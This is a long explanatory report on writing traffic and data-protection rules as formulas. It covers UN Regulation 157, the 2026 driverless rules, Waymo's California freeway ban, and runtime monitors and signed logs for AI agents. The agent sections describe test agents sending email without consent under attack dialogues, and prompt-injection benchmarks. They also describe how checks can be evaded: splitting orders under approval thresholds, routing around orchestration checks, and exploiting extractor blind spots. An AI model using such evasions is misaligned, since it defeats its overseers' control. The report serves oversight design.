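### Formulas in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. A human driver has to take over when the system signals them to. The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and the version in United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h. United Nations records list 57 parties to the regulation.

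At speeds up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is

d = v × t

where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and t is a time gap from a table. These are some of its rows:

| Speed | Time gap, cars and vans | Distance, cars and vans | Distance, lorries and buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.1 s | 3.1 m | 3.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s | 10.8 m | 15.0 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 30.6 m |
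| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 40.0 m |

This is simpler than the stopping formula in the previous section because it needs no assumptions about how hard either vehicle can brake. It is also more cautious. At 60 km/h, the stopping formula with a one-second reaction time and the same braking rates as before gives a car about 21 m.

Above 60 km/h the table no longer applies, and the system must keep whatever distance national traffic rules require. In Germany, that is the vague rule that researchers have spent years trying to formalise. The regulation therefore sets no numerical distance for the speeds at which a collision would do the most damage. It also sets no time limit for restoring the gap after another vehicle cuts in. The car must do so "at the next available opportunity" without braking harshly.

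A separate paragraph determines when the system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. In effect, the formula gives the car 0.35 seconds before it brakes at 6 m/s². For example, suppose a van moves in front of the car and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. The formula gives 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m. If the van is 15 m ahead, the car must not hit it. If it is 10 m ahead, this paragraph doesn't require the car to avoid it.

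The duty also applies only if the van holds a steady speed, slower than the car's, and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. A program could check all of this from a good recording. But GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists a proposal to clarify both the following-distance and the cut-in paragraphs, so the formulas evidently left some room for interpretation.

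The original text of *UN Regulation No 157* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) required the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" in conditions that the formulas didn't cover. The 2023 version accepts that a system might not avoid every collision in those conditions, but forbids it to switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. It also has a general requirement that the system be free of "unreasonable risks". A car could therefore satisfy all the formulas and still fail this broader standard.

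The lane-change rules handle missing data in a useful way. In general, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s². (Yu and colleagues used a much stricter limit of 0.7 m/s² for Chinese traffic.) If the sensors detect nothing behind, the car must assume that a vehicle is at the edge of their range, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Cars with short-range sensors therefore get fewer chances to change lanes. This assumption doesn't help if the sensors miss a vehicle within range.

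Authorities check these requirements mostly before sale. The manufacturer submits a sample vehicle to a technical service, which tests it on a track and on public roads and audits the design. The regulation also requires a data recorder, mainly to establish what happened between the system and the driver, such as when the system asked the driver to take over. A regulator probably could not use it to check whether a particular car kept 26.7 m from the car ahead on a particular day.

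### The 2026 rules for driverless systems

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all of the driving. They consist of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel text for countries that don't use the UN's approval system. In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had said the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

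A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as the draft's "center of gravity". Here is an invented fragment of one:

- Claim: the car handles motorway roadworks safely.
- Argument: it recognises cones, signs and closed lanes from far enough away to stop, and it slows down when it is unsure.
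- Evidence: 50,000 simulated roadworks, 300 on a test track, and the records of 2,000 that the car met on real roads with a safety driver.

An assessor would then look for weak points. For example, the simulated cones might be tidier than real ones, or the 2,000 real roadworks might include none at night. The authority can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, monitor and report on their cars' performance on the road, and fit a safety data recorder. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives the overall benchmark as performance at least as good as a competent human driver's.

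The UN's stated aim was to prevent each country from developing its own approach. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on autonomous vehicles quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the rules as neutral about technology and use. That neutrality is probably the main reason they rely on a safety case. Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road, so its drafters could list the important situations and write a formula for several of them. Nobody could do the same for rules that have to cover a delivery van, a city taxi and a motorway coach, all with different sensors.

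The disadvantage is that two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs also reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments. China is basing its national regulation on the UN draft but adding more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

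Manufacturers also write their own safety cases. When Britain consulted on its rules in 2025, some respondents objected that regulators would rely too heavily on these documents without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how regulators treat new medicines. This seems like the strongest objection to safety cases, because the manufacturer knows much more about the system than the assessor does and chooses which evidence to present. Manufacturers don't decide what a fixed test covers, although such a test is cruder.

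Uncertainty about what a rule's terms cover also remains a problem. In May, a representative of the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the drafting group agreed to discuss it further.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs authorisation before it can drive itself on public roads. It must pass a self-driving test, which requires that its maker intends it to travel autonomously and that it can do so "safely and legally". An organisation called the authorised self-driving entity then answers for whether the car continues to pass. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for problems during the journey. (A later section covers liability for harm.)

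The Act requires the government to publish safety principles for judging the word "safely". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document from June, proposes ten. Self-driving vehicles should:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- remain under control at all times
- predict, detect and respond to hazards
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
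- improve road safety for everyone
- interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
- interact safely with the emergency services
- drive themselves only within the limits of their design
- take account of the territory where they operate

A program could check parts of the first principle, such as speed limits and red lights. It could also check the ninth if a car's limits were defined as, for example, an area on a map, but the other principles are standards.

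The draft requires self-driving cars to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The department considers such drivers safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one, and partly because it would go beyond the UN rules and delay the cars' arrival.

The department also considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it for three main reasons. British trials are too small to produce significant results, the right benchmark varies by type of road, and collision figures are available only after the cars are in use.

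To illustrate the first reason with an invented figure, suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. A fleet that was no better than them would have about a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without one. So even a fleet that never crashed would have to drive about 30 million miles before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was safer. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025, but a company applying for its first British authorisation would have nothing comparable from British roads.

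The department wants assessors to look for the behaviour they would expect from a careful driver. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering something similar for lane keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This makes the standard less vague by tying it to people who judge driving for a living, but a program still couldn't apply it.

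The Department for Transport received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence, and they show how hard it is to measure whether driving is "careful and competent". A few respondents said that the phrase means different things to different people, and that case law doesn't fix an absolute standard for careless driving either. Others proposed partial measures, such as a reaction time below the 1.6 seconds that they said courts consider reasonable for a person. Many suggested monitoring cars in use by counting near misses and breaches of traffic rules as well as collisions. Several manufacturers and operators said that counting near misses was neither useful nor practical, and another respondent noted that there is usually no equivalent figure for human drivers.

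The formalised traffic rules described in the previous section would probably be most useful to Britain for counting breaches. A regulator could use a rising number of breaches to decide which cars to investigate, even if no particular number proved that a car was unsafe.

The consultation on the ten principles closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

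### Tickets, notices and a freeway ban

In California, parking rules are the easiest to enforce against approved self-driving cars, because a car can be parked illegally whether or not it has a driver.

Moving violations are harder to penalise because police normally ticket the driver. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, describes two different legal realities, one for human drivers and one for driverless cars. In California, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, so the notice serves more as evidence for the regulator than as a fine.

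The DMV's most serious recent action concerned closed roads. Earlier in 2026, Waymo's cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said the software defect might let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". Waymo later resumed driving on freeways.

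On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applied to its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

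Waymo's overall safety record was good at the time. The company claims its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and the British consultation cites similar figures as evidence that driverless cars can outperform the average driver. The statistics and the DMV's concern can both be right, because an average over millions of miles can hide a repeated failure in one rare situation. A numerical target for injuries would not have caught this failure, since the cars hadn't hit anybody.

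A formal traffic rule in the car might not have caught it either. "Do not enter a closed road" is easy to write in logic, but Waymo proposed to improve the software's detection of construction zones, which suggests that the cars often failed to detect that the road was closed. A monitor using the same information would have recorded compliance. Checking the cars' locations against the highway authority's list of closures would have worked better, provided the list was accurate and up to date.

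To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions no timetable or specific test for the cars, so the DMV will apparently have to judge whatever evidence Waymo submits.

The DMV acted within a week of the November incidents because Waymo needs its permission to operate, and Waymo must now prove that its cars are fit to return. A shop's customer-service agent needs no such permit. If the agent kept sending marketing emails without consent, the regulator would usually have to prove the violations before acting, which would require good records of what the agent did.

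## Checking an AI agent's actions as it works

A shop can control its customer-service agent more tightly than a highway authority can control a car, because the agent acts mostly through tools, and the shop can place software between the agent and each tool. This software, called a runtime monitor, checks each action as the agent attempts it and can allow, change, block or escalate it. C-Trace, the program that stopped the marketing email in the earlier example, is a runtime monitor that Kahani and colleagues published in June 2026.

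### Turning a conversation into events

C-Trace records a conversation as a list of events of six types: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, recorded consents, and erasure requests. It labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. C-Trace takes most of the purposes from the shop's policy file. A separate program, the extractor, identifies the data categories by searching messages and tool arguments for items such as email addresses.

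This is a simplified version of the marketing example:

| Event | Type | What happens | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | The customer gives an email address and order number and asks for a refund | Email, order number | None |
| 2 | Tool call | `lookup_customer` | Email, order number | Support |
| 3 | Tool call | `refund_item` | Order number | Support |
| 4 | Assistant message | The agent confirms the refund | None | None |
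| 5 | User message | The customer claims to have consented to marketing yesterday and asks to sign up | Email | None |
| 6 | Tool call | `send_marketing_email` | Email | Marketing |

### Four duties as predicates

C-Trace checks four GDPR duties, each written as a predicate. The consent predicate is:

∀i, c ∈ C(eᵢ), p ∈ Π(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ p ∉ LegInt ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, p, ⊤)

Here eᵢ is an event, C(eᵢ) is its set of data categories and Π(eᵢ) is its set of purposes. LegInt is the list of purposes that the shop treats as legitimate interests. The formula means that if an event uses personal data for a purpose that isn't on that list, the trace must already contain a recorded consent for that purpose.

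Event 2 uses an email address for support, which is on the list, so it passes. Event 6 uses an email address for marketing, which isn't on the list, so C-Trace looks for a marketing consent among events 1 to 5. Event 5 doesn't count because it is only a user message, so C-Trace finds no consent and blocks the email. It would also block the email if the customer had consented yesterday, unless the shop's system had copied that consent into today's trace.

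The formula is looser than the law because it doesn't specify who gave consent or check whether the customer has since withdrawn it. Neither omission matters much in a short chat with one customer, but an agent working through a mailing list would need a stricter version.

The other three predicates are simpler:

| Duty | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose of an event is on the shop's declared list | Exporting a customer's address to an analytics service |
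| Data minimisation | A tool call contains only data needed for at least one of its purposes | Adding a date of birth and government ID to a customer lookup |
| Erasure | After a customer asks for erasure, no later event discloses that customer's details | Reading the customer's address back to them |

Kahani and colleagues also wrote the predicates in temporal logic. With the operators from the section on traffic rules, the erasure duty is G(erasure(s) → G(not mentions(s))), where s is the customer. A monitor can't confirm that a rule always holds while more events may follow, so it checks for a violation. The violation is mentions(s) and O(erasure(s)), which means that the current event mentions a customer who asked for erasure earlier.

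A third version is written in Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine, so that an auditor can run the policy on a stored trace without C-Trace. The main program gave the same verdicts as the temporal-logic version on all 400 traces in one comparison, and the same verdicts as the Rego version on all 720 traces in another. The three programs therefore almost certainly apply the same policy, though these comparisons don't test whether that policy is a correct interpretation of the GDPR.

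### Forward, redact or block

C-Trace forwards an event that satisfies all four predicates. If the only problem is unnecessary data, such as a date of birth in a customer lookup, C-Trace can redact the data and check the event again. Otherwise it blocks the event.

C-Trace keeps two traces. The accepted trace contains only what it let through, and the agent continues from that trace. The audit trace contains everything, including blocked actions and the reasons for blocking them. Checking an event takes a median of 1.8 millionths of a second, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to reply.

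### How well C-Trace worked

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical-records agent and a bank-onboarding agent. All four used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers set it up not to refuse requests, which makes sense for testing a monitor because there is nothing to catch if the model refuses an attack.

Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each duty. A language model generated half of them by rewording a few requests to sound, for instance, urgent or legalistic. The other half opened with a prompt from a public collection of attacks and then named the tool the agent should use.

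Without a monitor, the agents often broke the rules. The shopping agent sent marketing email without consent in every consent attack. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data, let through 98% of these emails because it checks each message separately and doesn't track whether anyone consented earlier. It did better against excessive data collection, where the problem is visible in a single message.

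With perfect labels, C-Trace let no violations through and raised no false alarms on 100 harmless dialogues per agent. The test for whether an attack succeeded is separate code, but it applies much the same conditions as C-Trace to the same kind of trace, so a monitor with perfect labels should let no violations through unless it has a bug.

The more useful test removed data labels at random. A separate test added wrong labels to harmless conversations. The table gives the worst result among the four agents in each case.

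| Share of labels affected | Consent violations missed | Purpose violations missed | Minimisation violations missed | Erasure violations missed | False alarms from added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

Purpose limitation stays at zero only because the test removed data labels but not purpose labels. If a shop assigned the wrong purpose to a tool, this predicate would fail too.

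The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini the text of the relevant GDPR articles and had it judge 251 of the violations independently. Its judgments matched their measure in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of consent cases. They attribute the lower figure to ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel needs consent. A small model's judgments are weak evidence about the law, but lawyers might well disagree about the same cases.

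### Why labelling is the weak point

The consent predicate applies only to events that contain personal data. If the extractor fails to recognise an email address, event 6 appears to contain none, so the predicate is not applied and the email goes out. Improving the predicate's logic would not prevent this, because the mistake happens in the extractor.

Random errors are probably also less harmful than real ones. An extractor that doesn't recognise addresses written as "alice at example dot com" will miss them every time, and an attacker who discovers this can rely on it.

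In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the labelling errors of their program, which sorts tools into classes such as payments and deletions by looking for keywords in the tools' names. Its labels matched hand-made ones for 47 of 54 tools, and its mistakes were systematic. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched "Slack", so the program treated tools with "Slack" in their names as approvals.

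They then ran five general rules on recorded agent runs from existing security tests. Each rule requires approval before a risky action, such as a payment or deletion. In AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, which would make the agent nearly useless.

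None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" prohibited every payment. This resulted from the test's design rather than the logic. Better labelling could not have fixed it, because users in that test send one message at the start and never get a chance to approve anything.

A more specific rule did better. It flags a payment only if the recipient hasn't appeared earlier in the customer's account records. Compared with flagging every payment, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. (A later section covers how an attacker can plant a false record.)

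Kekatos and colleagues found no real timestamps in any of the three collections of agent runs they examined for attacks or unsafe behaviour, so nobody could use the collections to test a rule like "consent within the last 24 hours". They propose that agents log twelve fields for every event, including the time, recipient, source of the information and an identifier for any approval. A regulator could probably achieve more by requiring a log like this than by improving its formulas.

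### From an article of law to a point in the program

C-Trace does nearly all its work before an action takes effect. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a more general design with four places to enforce a rule, illustrated with an agent that buys supplies for a company:

- A gate before the action, which can stop a purchase order that needs approval.
- A monitor during the action, which can interrupt a tool that is taking too long or running up costs.
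- An auditor after the action, which can't undo an order but can slow down the next one if the company has spent too much that day.
- A router that sends difficult cases to a person and returns the decision to the agent.

Besanson also follows one legal duty from text to code. Article 14 of the AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively and override their output. For the purchasing agent, the company interprets this to mean that a manager must approve any order of €50,000 or more. The condition for sending an order to a manager is then:

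```
tool(action) = create_purchase_order
and amount(action) >= 50,000
```

The complete rule also records its source (Article 14), its type (escalation), where the check runs (the gate) and what happens next. The order waits up to 600 seconds for a manager to respond, and the program refuses it if nobody does. If unanswered orders went through instead, the agent would have the most freedom when its supervisors were busiest.

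Nearly all the legal difficulty is in choosing the €50,000 threshold, which Article 14 doesn't specify. As with trading limits, the company picks the number, and Besanson says it should make that decision with its lawyers and document it. An agent could also split an order to stay under the threshold, as a later section discusses.

Besanson compared SARC with four alternatives in a simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times. Under the simulated company's rules, large orders need approval, new suppliers need a review, and the agent should slow down when spending reaches €475,000 in 24 hours. The table shows averages per 1,000 orders.

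| Design | Large orders without approval | New suppliers without review | Times over the spending limit | Cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 27 | 132 | 950 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19 | 133 | 947 | 0 |
| Fixed rules in the workflow | 0 | 129 | 936 | 0 |
| Policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937 | 134 |
| SARC | 0 | 0 | 99 | 160 |

These results mostly follow from the rules Besanson gave each design. SARC stayed under the spending limit more often because it was the only design with an instruction to slow down, and Besanson says a policy engine with the same instruction should do about as well. The simulation contained no language model and no real orders, but it does illustrate that a check before the action prevents violations that an audit can only record.

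Besanson then made the check miss 10% of violations and the enforcement software fail 5% of the time, and 3.7 large orders per 1,000 went through without approval. Simple multiplication gives about 3.9, since about 14.5% of the original 27 would get through.

The last column of the table may matter most in practice. At six minutes per case, 160 cases take 16 hours of staff time. Besanson treats human oversight as a queue and argues that oversight isn't effective if the average wait exceeds the time in which someone can still stop or reverse the action. A regulator could measure the wait from the log, which would be a better test of oversight than a document stating that a human is in the loop.

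A rule's strength also depends on where it is stored. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest option because the model may ignore it. A check in the software that coordinates the agent is stronger, but the agent may find a way around it. A check inside the tool, or outside the agent's software, is the hardest to avoid. Knight Capital's trading losses support this ranking.

### Policy files and policy engines

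A company also needs a way to write its rules down so that compliance staff can review them and software can apply them. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file for each deployed agent. Compliance specialists write the card, and engineers make sure the agent follows it. Each rule allows an action, denies it, or escalates it to a person. The card also lists what the agent must log, who approved any exceptions, and when those exceptions expire.

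One example covers a bank's payment agent in the UK. In simplified form, three of its rules are:

- Allow a payment of up to £2,000 to an existing payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70 and the device seems trustworthy.
- Escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or higher, if the customer's location doesn't match, or if a new payee would get £1,000 or more.
- Deny if the customer hasn't passed identity checks or the payment matches a sanctions list.

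If a customer sends £500 to an existing payee from an unexpected location, and everything else is normal, the first rule allows the payment and the second escalates it. Presumably the stricter rule should take precedence, but the software needs an explicit instruction to apply it. None of the rules covers a £3,000 payment to an existing payee with a low risk score, though the full card may do so elsewhere.

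Mavračić supplies a program that validates cards, but it mainly checks that each card is complete and well formed, for example that the dates make sense and every rule has a permitted result. It doesn't appear to search for conflicting rules, which Catala does for exceptions in tax law. Mavračić validated example cards for banking, healthcare and defence but reports no measurements of agents using them.

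A card still needs something to enforce it. One candidate is a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent, which takes a structured description of a request and returns a decision. Many companies already use it to control who can access which software. It doesn't remember earlier requests by itself, so the surrounding software has to supply the history for a consent rule.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) uses Open Policy Agent to check generative AI systems against Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which cover high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The paper sets out 43 criteria to apply during development, at release and in use. They replace vague phrases such as "appropriate levels" with recorded numbers that people can challenge. For example, a system's robustness score must stay above a fixed floor and within a set margin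 of a baseline.

Unlike Besanson, they tested real deployments, an advisory chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day and a content generator that produces 3,500 items a day. Their checks found all 12 problems that a manual expert audit had found, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. They don't report how many false alarms the checks raised, and matching one audit doesn't show whether both methods missed other problems. Much of their checking also covers the quality and documentation of the system rather than whether a particular action was lawful.

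The best argument given for continuous checks is a case in which someone rebuilt the index that a system searches for information. The share of answers with made-up content then rose from 4% to 9%. The model hadn't changed, so nothing triggered a new assessment under the Act.

### Letting a model judge the rules

Many rules for agents concern what the agent writes, so there may be no tool name or amount to check. For example, a benefits chatbot might have to cite the regulation it is applying. There can also be a lot of these rules. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* that New York City's chatbot for businesses was subject to more than 2,000.

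A small language model trained for the task answers questions about an agent's output with yes, no or not applicable. It reads the conversation once and answers each question separately. On one high-end chip, it can answer 1,000 questions about a conversation of roughly 3,000 words in under two seconds.

It correctly answered 88.8% of questions about invented conversations, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4. The questions were drawn from the AI Act, the GDPR and US investment rules. On questions from two sets of rules it hadn't trained on, the figures were 77.7% and 75.5%. Stronger general models have appeared since. Even 88.8% is low for enforcement, because a reply checked against the 14 GDPR questions would get one or two wrong verdicts on average.

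The results on 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits are more worrying. The best version of the verifier was right 87% of the time, but it approved about 20% of the violations, usually with high confidence, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would catch few of them. "Not applicable" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a rule doesn't apply or that the conversation doesn't contain enough information to judge it. An auditor could ignore the first case but should probably investigate the second. Pitis and colleagues recommend their verifier for monitoring and for choosing cases to escalate, not for enforcing rules by itself.

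Besanson opposes any use of a second language model in the check, because it adds delay and is unpredictable in the same way as the agent. That seems right for a purchase order, where the amount is already a number. Leaving the model out is less practical for free text, which something has to interpret.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, suggest a compromise. Their system, TRAC, uses a language model only to label events, and uses temporal logic to check whether the sequence breaks a rule. For the rule "do not ship before payment", the model would label a message as confirming a payment, and the logic would check whether payment came before shipping.

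The tests of TRAC used three simulated settings: delivering packages, cooking in a text-based game and running science experiments. Small models that only labelled events did as well as or better than leading models that judged the whole log. The models that judged whole logs became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. These results support using logic to check the sequence of events. However, the proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes perfect labels, so TRAC has the same weakness as C-Trace.

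TRAC has three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated and not yet decided. A duty with no deadline stays undecided until it is met, because a violation can't be proved from a finite log. For example, a company that must "eventually" pay an invoice might still pay tomorrow. A regulator who wants to enforce such a duty by machine has to add a time limit.

### Duties that a trace doesn't show

Most duties are only partly visible in what an agent does:

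| Duty | What a trace can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The shop recorded consent before the email | Whether the opt-in box was clear |
| Data minimisation | Which data the agent put into a tool call | How long the shop keeps the data |
| Erasure | The agent stopped disclosing the customer's details | Whether the shop deleted them from its backups |
| Human oversight | A manager approved the order after eight minutes | Whether the manager read it |
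| Assessing privacy risks in advance | Almost nothing | Whether the shop did the assessment, and did it well |

C-Trace can therefore give a perfect score despite serious breaches of the GDPR. Besanson sets a similar limit for the AI Act, leaving out the quality of training data, testing before release and the formal assessment of a system's conformity. Inspectors will still have to read documents and interview people to check these.

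Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want to automate much of this work too. They argue that AI systems change too often for human assessors to keep up. Their proposal has an Inspector, which diagnoses violations, and a Mechanic, which repairs them, for example by correcting a dataset or retraining a model. The Inspector then checks the repair. It would need to be accurate and fast, and its information would have to be:

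- comprehensive, covering everything relevant to compliance, including training data and the system's intended use
- concurrent, meaning up to date
- attestable, so that someone can verify information from an untrusted source.

C-Trace is fast and up to date but far from comprehensive. Nobody has yet built the full system or the test that Marino and Lane describe for it. The test would consist of complete snapshots of AI systems that experts have labelled as compliant or not. Marino and Lane acknowledge that the labels would be hard to produce, because compliance can be a matter of judgment.

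They consider it worse for the Inspector to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm. This is sensible for a shop deciding whether to hold back an email, because a false alarm there does little harm. A regulator deciding whether to fine the shop should usually worry more about false accusations, so the two might need different thresholds even if they run the same check.

The regulator would also depend on a log that the shop produced. Remote attestation means verifying information without direct access to the system behind it, and Marino and Lane call it an open problem.

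## How a regulator can verify an agent it did not build

A shop that runs a monitor such as C-Trace has good evidence that its agent follows the shop's policy. A data-protection authority has much less, because the shop controls the monitor, the computer it runs on and the log. The shop could switch the monitor off on busy days, or delete entries before an inspection. An authority can get better evidence in several ways, each of which requires it to trust a different party.

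| Method | What it establishes | Access needed | Who mainly pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at the regulated action | The required evidence was present when the action went through | Control of a system the action must pass through | Operator of that system | The action takes another route, or the evidence is false |
| Required monitor with signed logs | Nobody altered the recorded history | The log and a way to check its signatures | Deployer | The action never enters the log |
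| Tests by a regulator or auditor | How the agent behaved in the tests | A customer account, or a copy of the agent | Regulator, or a deployer that must hire an auditor | The agent behaves differently in use |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program ran | A signed report and the program's expected fingerprint | Deployer | Someone breaks the hardware, or the program is a poor check |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular calculation gave the stated result | The proof and a fingerprint of the private data | Deployer | The private data were false from the start |
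| Proof about the agent itself | A model of the agent meets a specification in every case it covers | The design, the model and the specification | Developer | The model or the specification leaves something out |

### A checkpoint at the regulated action

The best place for a check is often a system that the agent can't avoid and the deployer doesn't own. Trading venues already apply their own limits to every order, even if the trading firm's software has already checked it. A payment network or a government filing system could do the same, and the regulator would need no access to the agent.

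Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, designs a checkpoint of this kind and illustrates it with an agent that prescribes medicines. The agent decides what to prescribe but has no authority to issue the prescription. It has to go through four steps:

- The agent tells a central hub what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the evidence it needs.
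- The agent collects the evidence from independent sources, such as the patient's records, a drug-interaction service and the licensing body. Each source signs its answer, along with the identifier and an expiry time.
- The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed policy. For a controlled drug, for example, the prescriber's licence must cover that class of drug.
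- If everything passes, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent a permit for that one action. Otherwise it refuses.

The agent can't forge evidence without the sources' signing keys, and it can't reuse old evidence because the identifier would be wrong. A similar checkpoint could work for marketing email if email providers refused to send it without an entry from an independent register of consents. But shops currently keep their own consent records, so somebody would have to build and pay for the register first.

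The hub can confirm that a source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. Facts can also change between the check and the action, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends short expiry times for anything that might change suddenly, such as a licence. An agent could still split a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check. Collecting several signed statements is probably too slow and expensive for routine actions. The proof-of-concept code has been public since May 2026, but Salfeld-Nebgen reports no measurements of how well it works.

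### Signed logs and Proof of Execution

Many actions don't pass through a central point where they can easily be checked. For these, a law could require deployers to run an approved monitor and keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Such logs usually use a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint that changes if the record does. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, and the logging software signs every entry. If the shop edits entry 40, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But a shop that holds the signing key could rewrite every entry from 40 onwards and sign them again. To guard against this, an outsider has to hold the key or regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint, which is tiny and reveals nothing about customers.

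Rhodes and Kang (2026) build a complete design around a log like this in *Proof of Execution*. They work for the company AlphaBitCore and wrote the design with regulated industries in mind. The design divides an agent's work between four components. The planner (the AI model) proposes an action. The gateway allows or refuses it under a "contract" that lists what the agent may do and when that permission expires. The effector carries out allowed actions and is the only component with the passwords needed to change anything. The recorder signs each event and adds it to the log.

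Afterwards, a separate program checks that:

- the gateway authorised the task under a contract that was in force
- every action that changed something had the gateway's permission and stayed within its scope
- no action that changed something followed from a refusal
- the signatures and fingerprints are intact
- the recorded inputs and settings match their fingerprints, so that someone can replay the run.

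If all of this holds, the system issues a certificate. In one example, an agent looks up two weeks of share prices. If somebody later replaces the prices in the log, the fingerprints no longer match. The agent's contract doesn't permit it to place orders with a broker, so the gateway blocks any attempt to do so. If the log then shows a trade resulting from a blocked request, the run is invalid.

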